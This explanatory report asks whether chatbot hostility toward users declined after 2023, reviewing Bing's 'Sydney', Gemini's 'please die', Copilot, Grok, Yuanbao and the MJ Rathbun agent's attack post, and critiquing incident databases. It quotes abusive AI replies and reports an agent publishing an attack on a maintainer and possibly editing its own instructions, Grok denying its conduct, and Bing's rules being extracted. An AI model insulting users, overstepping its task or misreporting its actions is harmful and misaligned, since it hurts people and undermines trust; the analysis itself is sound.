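# Did Hostile Replies from Mainstream Chatbots Become Rarer After 2023?

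## What counts as a hostile reply, and why its frequency is disputed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok usually answer politely, but occasionally one insults or threatens a user. The best-known case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft at first admitted only people from a waiting list, which a million people joined within 48 hours, according to The Conversation. Testers soon posted screenshots of replies that belittled them. Many called the chatbot Sydney, after a Microsoft codename that repeatedly appeared in its replies.

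A user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot when the second Avatar film was showing in Blackpool, and it replied that the film was not out yet because December 2022 was still in the future, Fortune (2023) reported. After the user objected, a later reply accused the user of deceit and bad intentions and said "You have not been a good user", according to The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023). In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien described a long conversation in which the chatbot compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence tying him to a 1990s murder, and called him short and ugly. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded his screen while the chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin him and then deleted the message, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No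 Laughing Matter*. In the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft published its first explanation on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge*. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering and take on the tone of the user's messages. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it. O'Brien's experience fits this explanation only in part, since he got defensive replies after a handful of questions about the chatbot's past mistakes. Longer sessions seem to have made hostile replies more likely without being necessary for them.

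Two days later Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges each and fifty a day. Few people would notice. Microsoft's second *The new Bing & Edge* post said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) cited a spokesperson who said that 90% had fewer than 15. The following week the company raised the caps to six and sixty. In *The new Bing and Edge* it attributed the problem to "a handful of cases" and said that its internal testing would not typically find such long conversations. By September the limit was 30 exchanges, and Search Engine Roundtable noted that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, had written that nobody reached it.

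A cap of this kind prevents the conversations in which the model tended to go wrong, without changing the model itself. Microsoft was also changing other things. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, observed that the chatbot began to end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each change contributed to the calm that followed.

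### What the term covers

A hostile reply is a message in which an assistant threatens, insults or demeans the person it is talking to, or wishes them harm. Instructions for making a poison are harmful advice, and a racist joke is hate speech about third parties. Either may do more damage than an insult, but neither counts as a hostile reply because neither attacks the user. Flattery and factual errors are also separate faults. In the Avatar exchange, the chatbot's mistake about the year was a factual error, and the hostility began when it attacked the user for pointing the mistake out.

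Roose's famous conversation is a marginal case under this definition. The chatbot's declaration of love was unsettling and arguably manipulative, but it did not threaten or insult him. The transcript in *RealHarm*, Lejeune, Liu and colleagues' collection of publicly reported chatbot failures, includes a passage that comes closer to meeting the definition. After Roose had pressed several times for more, the chatbot called him pushy, manipulative and possibly cruel, and told him to go away.

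The question of frequency concerns mainstream assistants, the general-purpose chatbots that large developers offer to the public. Companion apps, which play a friend or a lover, are a different product and have different faults. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts the harmful behaviour of one such app, Replika, into six categories. It lists harassment and verbal abuse separately from misinformation, privacy violations, the encouragement of self-harm and "relational transgression", which includes behaviour such as manipulation. Anyone counting hostile replies needs a similar separation, because a total for "harmful outputs" can change for reasons unrelated to insults.

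Software makes the separation difficult because toxicity classifiers score text for abusive, sexual, violent or hateful content but do not identify whom it is aimed at. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 223 messages from users to chatbots that a classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but that a list of direct insults, threats and similar phrases had missed. Only 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked it to produce something toxic. The same confusion should arise with chatbot replies, where a villain's speech in a story the user requested can score as high as a real threat.

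Developers' standard tests don't help much either. Most safety benchmarks check whether a model complies with a harmful request, according to *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), so a model could pass all of them and still be rude.

### Provoked and unprovoked replies

A hostile reply is provoked if it follows insults, role play, a trick prompt or a request for hostility from the user, and unprovoked if it follows ordinary use. The person who asked about Avatar was using the chatbot in an ordinary way, asking for a film time and then correcting a wrong date. Roose had introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", asked the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible, and carried on after it asked to change the subject. Sean McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, read that log as improvisation, with the model playing along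 in the scene it was given.

Many cases are harder to classify. An NPR reporter said in a broadcast carried by WFAE (2023) that the insults against O'Brien began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut down the chatbot. A critical question is not an insult, so his case is strictly unprovoked under the definition, though few people using a chatbot for everyday tasks would ask that question. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had coaxed the chatbot into disclosing its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked only what it knew about him, and the reply described him as a potential threat. Bing fed web search results into the model along with the user's message, so a provocation from one conversation could enter another. In another exchange, recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, the chatbot threatened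 to expose his personal information "if you provoke me".

The order of events is often the decisive evidence, but screenshots tend to omit it. To address this, Zhang and colleagues classified each Replika case by who initiated the harm and how directly the AI took part in it. This classification requires a transcript that goes back far enough to show who started.

The distinction between provoked and unprovoked replies matters for any trend because the number of provoked replies depends on how many people try to provoke them. After the Sydney transcripts spread, curious users had a reason to try for their own. If those users later lose interest, the number of hostile replies will fall even if the models don't change. Zeng and colleagues found a related effect when they compared 24 chatbots. The share of conversations with harassing messages from users was thirteen times higher for the highest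 chatbot than for the lowest, and most of the variation was already present in users' first messages, before the chatbot had written anything, so some models attract more hostile users than others. If more users try to provoke an assistant each year, it could produce more provoked replies even while becoming harder to provoke. Unprovoked replies are better evidence of a model's own tendencies, and they are the ones ordinary users have reason to worry about.

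### Why safety training does not reach zero

A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes quarrels, so when a conversation reads like one, the model is more likely to produce an angry reply. Developers can reduce that likelihood in several ways.

The best-known safeguard is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's replies, and further training makes replies like the ones they preferred more likely and replies like the ones they disliked less likely. TIME compares this to training a dog with treats and scoldings. Developers also write rules. In constitutional AI, a model checks replies against a list of written principles, and the results are used in training. Developers send other rules with each message as standing instructions, which Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account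 of the product's safeguards, calls the metaprompt. Finally, an output filter, which is a separate program, scores what the model has written and can withhold it or replace it with something bland.

Each of these safeguards lets some hostile replies through. Lazar had time to read the threat before the filter removed it, and O'Brien read a toxic answer before a fun fact about a cereal mascot replaced it. A filter that looks for violence or slurs may let through a remark about someone's bad posture. Human raters see only a sample of conversations, whereas Microsoft expected its users to have "millions of different kinds". And since a model normally picks its words partly by chance, a reply that training has made very improbable can still come up if enough people talk for long enough. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, made a much larger claim in TIME, calling this training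 a smiling mask on a system that remains alien underneath. The frequency question does not depend on that claim, because even a small probability can produce some hostile replies.

A comparison O'Brien drew at the time makes it fairly clear that training makes a large difference. ChatGPT came from the same OpenAI technology as Bing but was far less likely to produce insults. The researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and one explanation in the comments was that Microsoft had released a model without the human-feedback training ChatGPT had received. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* relays a Wall Street Journal story that is consistent with this explanation. It reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against putting inadequately trained technology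 into Bing. If this explanation is right, the Bing of February 2023 was an unusually bad starting point, and almost any later assistant would seem mild by comparison.

### Counts, rates and the two readings

"Rarer" can refer to the count of hostile replies or to their rate. The count is the number of recorded episodes in a period. The rate is the number of hostile replies divided by exposure, the amount of use in which one could have occurred, measured in users, conversations or messages. The rate matters more to an individual user, but the public mostly gets counts because only the developers see all the conversations. The rate is unknown even for Bing. Microsoft's posts from that month gave the share of long sessions and reported that 71% of ratings on the chatbot's answers were a thumbs up, but they didn't give the total number of conversations or the number of hostile replies.

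Collections of bad examples cannot show how often hostile replies occur. Zhang and colleagues found harmful behaviour in 29.3% of their Replika material, but users had picked those excerpts to post on Reddit. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because one incident can cover several hostile exchanges. The AI Incident Database files The Register's article, which includes both the Avatar quarrel and the threats to Lazar, under a single incident.

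The count of hostile replies depends on the chance of publicity, which is the probability that a hostile reply becomes a viral episode, one that spreads widely on social media and that news outlets report. In November 2022, during a trial in India, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out that Gupta had also sworn at it. The customer service representative did not understand the complaint, and it drew no public attention until the following February, when similar messages became front-page news after a famous product launch. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Parakhin had believed a year of trials brought "literally zero negative feedback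 of this type", though he later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

One view is that assistants have since become tame. Roose argued this in February 2024 in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. He had tested dozens of chatbots, hoping to find some of Sydney's edge, but none came close, and the complaint he heard most was that they were boring. He offered a plausible explanation. AI companies earn their money from corporate clients who will not tolerate outbursts, they fear regulators, lawsuits and bad press, and they have the training methods to subdue a chatbot's personality. His testing is some evidence that hostile replies became rarer, because a fault that had been easy to trigger in early 2023 had become hard for a motivated tester to find. But a person trying dozens of chatbots cannot detect an event that happens once in a million conversations,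 and Roose was looking for charisma as much as for insults.

The opposite reading is that incidents keep rising. Its supporters can point to the growing totals in incident databases and to later episodes involving other companies' assistants. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion also proposed a mechanism, arguing that the Sydney transcripts would end up in later models' training text. About a year and a half after the original episode, the same commenter reported Sydney-like personas in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's own Copilot. The Indian trial also supports this reading, since it shows that users can receive abuse during a quiet period in the news. But the database totals are counts, and they would show a rising rate only if hostile replies had grown faster than chatbot use, which incident databases do not record.

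## Hostile replies that became public, 2023 to 2026

Abusive output from mainstream assistants made the news at least six times between February 2024 and February 2026. The table lists those episodes in order, along with an attack by an autonomous agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. It includes only cases that reporters noticed, so it is probably incomplete, and it ends in February 2026.

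| Date | Product | What it wrote | What people had done | Provoked? | What the company said and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Copilot (Microsoft) | Told a user it did not care whether they lived or died | Said they had PTSD and asked for no emojis | Disputed | Blamed prompts designed to bypass its safety systems; strengthened its filters |
| November 2024 | Gemini (Google) | Called a student a burden on society and asked him to die | Pasted in homework and quiz questions | No | Called the reply nonsensical; moved to disable sharing of the chat |
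| March 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Swore at a user in Hindi | Made harsh comments after a request went unanswered | Yes | Discussed the matter with India's IT ministry |
| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Praised Hitler, insulted politicians, described violence against a named man | Often asked for such posts, but not always | Mostly; few posts were aimed at the person asking | Blamed outdated instructions; removed them and published the new ones |
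| January 2026 | Yuanbao (Tencent) | Told a user to get lost | Asked for changes to some code | No | Called it a rare model error; began an internal review |
| February 2026 | Yuanbao (Tencent) | Put an obscene insult in a New Year image | Asked for several revisions | No sign of it | Blamed abnormal output over several turns; said it had fixed the problem |
| February 2026 | "MJ Rathbun", an agent with an anonymous operator | Published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer | Rejected the agent's code | Outside the definition | The operator denied ordering the attack |

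The table leaves out the delivery firm DPD's customer-service bot, which swore at a customer in January 2024. DPD blamed a faulty system update, according to The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*.

### Replies with no known trigger

The Gemini case is the best documented of these. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was doing homework next to his sister when the chatbot told him to die, and he said the message scared him "for more than a day", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. The whole conversation was available through a public link, so anyone could check what he had typed. Most of the Bing screenshots from 2023 had not allowed that.

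The transcript, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains twenty prompts, and Gemini's first nineteen answers were ordinary. In the first eight prompts, Reddy had the chatbot rework answers about retirement income and the financial exploitation of older people, asking it to turn lists into paragraphs, to "add more", and to leave his punctuation alone. He then mixed requests for short explanations with questions pasted from an online quiz, many of them about elder abuse. One asked which of four options described physical abuse, and another asked the same about neglect. At least one of the nineteen answers was wrong, because Gemini chose financial blackmail as the example of psychological abuse when another option was harassment and threats. Reddy did not object, so there was no argument like the one over the date that preceded Bing's insults in the Avatar exchange.

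The twentieth prompt ran two quiz questions together. It began with a true-or-false statement about children who live with their grandparents, followed by the heading of question 16, the word "Listen", some blank lines, and a statement that people's social networks expand as they age. Gemini answered neither question. It wrote that its message was for him alone, and continued, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It called him a drain on the earth and a stain on the universe, and ended by asking him to die.

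Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. In a statement on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, the company added that the incident appeared to be isolated and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation. Neither statement gave a cause. "Non-sensical" is an odd description of a message that was fluent and plainly addressed to its reader, although it had no connection to the question. Reddy and his sister objected to the word because a similar message could push someone who was alone and considering self-harm over the edge.

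Some users on Reddit and other forums suspected that Reddy had manipulated Gemini, perhaps with a hidden instruction. He denied it, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether manipulation could produce such a reply. The transcript contains no insult, role play or request for hostility. The shared page may have failed to display some input, but Google had its own records and a strong motive to mention a trick if it had found one. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* also found no sign of provocation, and its writer could not recall an earlier case of a chatbot telling a user to die unprompted.

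Another theory is that Gemini reacted to cheating. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user argued that stray text from the quiz page revealed that Reddy was cheating on a test about elder abuse, and that the reply was appropriate. Another user answered that a model predicts text, and that a death wish is a design failure. Cheating is a somewhat plausible trigger for the reply, since internet training data includes many examples of people scolding cheats, but Gemini had answered six earlier prompts with quiz numbers still attached without complaint. The last prompt differed from those only slightly, in that it contained two questions instead of one, showed a point value, and included the word "Listen", probably the label of a read-aloud button.

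According to PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self harm* (2024), one X user reported that the hostile replies came "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space", meaning a space typed after the end of the message. The same user found that the replies stopped after a short wait or a change of account. Google did not confirm the claim, but it could be true, because a model reads text in chunks, and an extra space can change the chunks and therefore the odds of what comes next. If the claim was right about the original prompt, the reply was less unusual than it seemed, and anyone who had typed the same characters that week might have received it.

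Other users continued the shared conversation and received more abuse. When one of them wrote "But I don't want to", Gemini drafted a reply saying that it would be best for everyone if they died. These later replies are little evidence of what triggered the original one, because the conversation already contained a wish for the user's death and a model tends to continue in the same vein as the text before it.

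The reply would count as unprovoked under any of these theories. Pasting a quiz question into a chatbot is ordinary use, even if the teacher would disapprove, and so is leaving a space at the end of a line.

Tencent's Yuanbao is one of China's most popular chatbots, with tens of millions of daily users. On 2 January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan wrote on the social network RedNote that it had answered coding requests with insults twice within two hours, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), which carried a South China Morning Post report. The chatbot had called one request dumb and asked, "Can't you debug it yourself?" *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) translated a longer passage in which it complained that the user was annoying and wasted other people's time, and finished with "Get lost now!" Jianghan shared screenshots and a screen recording.

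Tencent confirmed the episode the next day. It apologised in the comments under the post and said it had checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply and that, contrary to some guesses online, no employee had written it. Outsiders have only the company's account of the logs, but the admission went against Tencent's own interest, and blaming the user would have been easier. The case is therefore unusually good evidence that a mainstream assistant can still insult someone during ordinary work.

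Accounts differ on how many users were affected. The Star described one user, whereas TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reported that multiple users had shared screenshots and recordings. Tencent called the episode a low-probability anomaly, which does not explain the cause. An industry analyst, whom Li did not name, guessed that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data. The guess fits the wording, since an impatient programmer might write "Can't you debug it yourself?" to another, but nobody outside Tencent can test it.

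Six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image and then requested several changes. The chatbot replaced the greeting in the picture with an obscenity about "your mom", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). Tencent blamed "abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions", apologised, and said it had corrected the problem. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also attributes the insult to a model anomaly. This is a weaker example of a hostile reply than the January one because the obscenity replaced a greeting meant for family or friends, so it is unclear whom it addressed. The man's own messages are also not public in the way Reddy's are.

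All three replies came during long, repetitive work. Reddy was on his twentieth prompt, Jianghan had spent up to two hours on code changes, and the man in Xi'an had asked for one revision after another. Microsoft had also blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour in 2023. Models may drift from their usual behaviour as a conversation grows, or a long series of demands may resemble passages in their training text where somebody loses patience. It might also simply be that long conversations contain more replies, and so more chances for one to go wrong. Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

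### Provocation and changed instructions

*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that in February 2024 Microsoft's Copilot told a user who claimed to have PTSD and had asked it not to use emojis that it didn't "care if you live or die". Microsoft said that users had deliberately crafted the prompts behind such replies to get past its safety systems. But the data scientist Colin Fraser, who had received a cruel answer to a question about suicide, said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his prompts.

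Nobody disputes that users provoked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers in public threads on the social network X. In March 2025 a user there asked it for a list of "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts that follow each other, and made some harsh comments when it didn't answer. The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025) reported that Grok then replied in Hindi with slang and abuse. India's IT ministry contacted X to find out why. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Goes Desi* quoted a fairly mild part of the reply, in which Grok told the user to chill and supplied the list. As the reply went viral, other users, many of whom wanted to be insulted, goaded Grok into more of the same. NDTV described the results as witty and savage.

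The much larger Grok scandal of July 2025 involved hate speech and abuse about third parties, and the person who had asked the question was usually not the target. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Notes from Poland reported that, in Polish, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk "a fucking traitor" and insulted his wife. Polskie Radio noted that the attacks on Tusk answered provocative prompts. According to Malay Mail (2025), Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and a Turkish court had already blocked some of Grok's content after authorities said it had insulted President Erdogan.

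The closest thing to a hostile reply was Grok's treatment of Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher and political commentator in Minnesota. Several users prompted it to describe raping him, and it did so in graphic detail, according to Morrow and Eadicicco in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that it also explained how to pick the lock on his front door. The posts were public, and Stancil, who used X himself, could read them. For him this was surely worse than an insult in a private chat. But the posts fall outside the definition of a hostile reply because Grok was replying to other people, who had asked for them. A researcher who counted threats against identifiable people would include them. Grok denied having threatened anyone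 when CNN's reporters asked, but a chatbot's account of its own conduct is not reliable evidence.

xAI explained the cause in more detail than any other company in the table. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran experiments in which they changed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. The lines they blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo whatever hatred was already in the thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published its new standing instructions.

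Morrow and Eadicicco reported that xAI had openly added an instruction on the Sunday before, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and Notes from Poland linked the Polish insults to an update that weekend. Musk, however, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that a model can only repeat conspiracy theories that were in its training data. These explanations are compatible. The training data contained the material, the instructions made Grok more likely to repeat it, and users often asked for it, although Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

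The instruction to match a user's tone is clearly relevant to hostile replies, even though most of Grok's targets were not the users it was replying to. Microsoft had described the same tendency in Bing as an unintended effect of long sessions. A chatbot instructed to mirror its users will be rude to rude users, and the March exchange looked much like that, though xAI did not say whether the same instructions were in force then.

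Failures caused by changed instructions also follow a different pattern over time from rare random ones. An update reaches every user at once, so bad output can jump within hours and drop as soon as the company reverses the change. The 16-hour Grok incident would barely change a yearly average. A test run on 8 July would have given an alarming result, but the same test a week earlier might have found nothing.

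### An agent's public attack

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had never used the agent. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent's account had submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the submission (Willison, 2026). The project requires human involvement in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to its post about him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February and reports that the post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims that he disputed.

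In a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the attack and tried to work out whether a person had been behind it. He reported that the agent's activity record showed it had published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of working at regular intervals, day and night. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, saying that the usual instruction was something like "you respond, dont ask me". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are his own estimates, made without access to the agent's full logs.

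The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for setting up such agents on one's own machine. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to make a model misbehave. He could not tell who had written the combative lines. OpenClaw allows an agent to edit its own file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared.

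An agent's public post differs from a chat reply in ways that matter for counting. The agent's user, if it had one, was its operator and not Shambaugh, so the attack was not hostility towards the person the system was serving. MJ Rathbun was also not a mainstream assistant. Its operator switched between models from several companies, none of which could see everything the agent was doing. In a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites. If he is right, the safeguards of a finished chat product do not carry over when somebody builds an agent.

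A hostile blog post also does a different kind of harm from an insult in a chat, which the recipient can close without anyone else seeing it. Strangers may read the post and believe it, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The post can also reach other software. Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The outlet admitted that an AI tool had produced them and retracted the article.

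### How the mix of causes changed

Five of the seven episodes involved hostility towards the user, if the New Year image counts. The Copilot case of February 2024 and the Grok case of March 2025 were provoked, or allegedly so, while the Gemini case and both Yuanbao cases had no known trigger. Although the two latest cases were unprovoked, five cases are far too few to show that spontaneous outbursts are replacing provoked ones. If the five had occurred in random order, the last two would both have been unprovoked 30% of the time. The two Yuanbao cases also came from the same product within seven weeks, so they may share one fault. News outlets may also have stopped reporting provoked replies.

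The agent's attack is more likely to reflect a real change. Shambaugh wrote that such an attack had become possible only in the previous two weeks, with the release of OpenClaw. That may exaggerate how new the technology was, but nothing like it happened in 2023, when Bing could do no worse than threaten to ruin people.

The faults also differed in how many people they reached. In February 2023 Bing insulted or threatened many of its early testers within days. The Gemini case began with one student, and the Yuanbao reports of January involved one user or a handful, out of tens of millions a day. Once those stories had spread, anyone with a similar screenshot had a good reason to post it, yet much of the further abuse from Gemini came from people continuing Reddy's chat. This difference is the best evidence in the list that unprovoked hostility has become rarer. It suggests that later assistants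 lacked Bing's general tendency to become hostile to users and instead failed in unusual, narrow circumstances.

Tencent's check of its logs confirmed one unprovoked insult in 2026, so such insults were still possible almost three years after Sydney. The same reports can't be used to estimate how often they happened. Suppose Yuanbao had 20 million users a day, a low reading of "tens of millions". That comes to about 900 million days of individual use between 2 January and 16 February, against two publicised episodes. The number of insults could have been three or it could have been thousands, because most people insulted by a chatbot have no particular reason to tell a journalist.

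## Counts from incident databases

Two public databases of AI failures have steeply rising totals, which someone could cite as evidence that chatbots are hostile to users more often than they used to be. Both databases rely mainly on news coverage, but they turn it into entries in different ways.

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the harm or near-harm to qualify. If it did, they give the event a new incident number or attach the article to an existing incident. One incident can have many articles, which the database calls reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people and institutions respond to AI failures, analysed 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, or about five each.

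Editors also file a failure as a "variant" of an earlier incident, without a new number, when it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This rule appears on the AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 845*, which covers the Gemini reply that asked Vidhay Reddy to die. The total should have risen by only one even if Gemini had sent the same message to a hundred other students.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects news in many languages, groups the articles about each event, summarizes the event, and labels it an "incident" if it has already caused harm or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. For example, the software labeled the funding of AI-enabled weapons a "hazard" because nobody had yet reported any harm from the weapons.

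### How the totals grow

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor, which collects incidents more broadly, recorded a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month.

Both databases have grown since. The AI Incident Database's incident numbers had reached 1361 at the end of January 2026, and its *Chatbots* page lists incident 1783, so editors have added more than 420 incidents. The OECD monitor listed about 17,048 entries in September 2026, but that figure includes hazards, which Stanford's monthly counts leave out.

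Many of the additions are older events. Editors assign an incident number when they create the entry, which may be years after the event. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, publishes regular lists of additions. His *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) listed 148. By the dates in that list, only 56 of the events happened in those three months. Another 35 happened earlier in 2026, 53 before 2026, and four had no date. Atherton's roundup for the previous winter included deepfake videos from the Delhi election of February 2020.

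Of the 53 older events, 41 were from 2025. Stanford's figures date from early 2026, so these 41 would raise its 2025 total by about 11%. Stanford HAI warns that numbers for past years keep changing. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, according to TechRound. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page advises people not to treat the collection as "a static data product".

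Late entries make the most recent year look too small at first, so they don't explain the upward trend, and the true rise from 2024 to 2025 may turn out to be larger than 55%. Greater editorial effort is a more plausible explanation. The editors added 20 incidents in July 2024, according to Atherton's roundup for that month, and an average of 49 a month in the May to July 2026 batch.

Some of the extra entries came from deliberate searches. After reading about manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press, and 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Five consecutive entries, numbered 1487 to 1491, cover ChatGPT use by people linked to violent attacks, in events spread over 14 months. Atherton wrote that such clusters "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred".

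These searches partly correct the database's bias towards English-language media and highly visible cases, which Stanford HAI has noted. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton described similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites, which turned up fake advertisements from as early as 2023. Each search improves the record for one region but makes the trend harder to read, because a country can go from no recorded incidents to a dozen when nothing there has changed. The roundups mention no comparable search for rude chatbots, so a hostile reply in Chinese or Hindi could stay on a social network for years without an editor seeing it.

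News coverage is uneven even within one language. In the roundup for June and July 2025, Atherton called it "a distorting lens", contrasting the heavy coverage of Grok's praise for Hitler with the little attention given to deepfake campaigns in Burkina Faso. Hostile replies from famous chatbots make good headlines, so this bias should make them more likely to be reported. Their scarcity in the database is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that they are rare than it would be for, say, small frauds in countries with few reporters.

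The OECD monitor depends less on English, but its automation produces some odd entries. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about a report of more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. In these incidents, AI systems lied, ignored instructions, escaped their users' control or acted harmfully. OECD's *AI Chatbots Implicated in Violent Attacks and Suicide in North America* (2026) combines a school shooting in Canada with a suicide in the United States, which the AI Incident Database appears to list separately.

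Other entries describe events that may not have happened, or that happened only in a simulation. The OECD's software classified a story about AI replacing a company's programmers as an incident, even though its explanation described the information as "unverified and anonymous". The monitor also lists a study by the startup Emergence, in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand. Such studies can be important, but including them means the total can rise when researchers run more experiments, even if no user has encountered the problem.

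The OECD (2025) notes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise may come from the press writing more about AI in general. A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives another reason for caution, since the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, though, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures cover all kinds of AI failure in businesses, so they are no more specific to hostile replies than the database totals.

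### What the entries are about

Even an accurate total would reveal little about hostile replies, because very few entries concern them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database. The tracker attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images, after a sharp increase since 2022. Cybernews classed 179 of its 346 incidents for 2025, or 52%, as deepfakes.

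Since 2021, the share of incidents in the tracker that somebody caused intentionally has risen every year, while the share due to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. An unprovoked insult from a chatbot is an unintended malfunction, so it belongs to the category whose share is falling. This doesn't mean such malfunctions became less common, because a category can lose share and still grow when the total more than triples.

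The tracker's categories are too broad to isolate hostile replies. An automated classifier using the same MIT categories filed the Gemini reply under "exposure to toxic content", a label that would also fit a racist joke. The classifications also change when the software does. *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) announced a reclassification of the whole dataset and a new severity scale of 1 to 5 in place of 0 to 10, so severity charts from before and after the update are not comparable. The MIT AI Risk Repository also cautions that the underlying reports are submitted by the public and experts.

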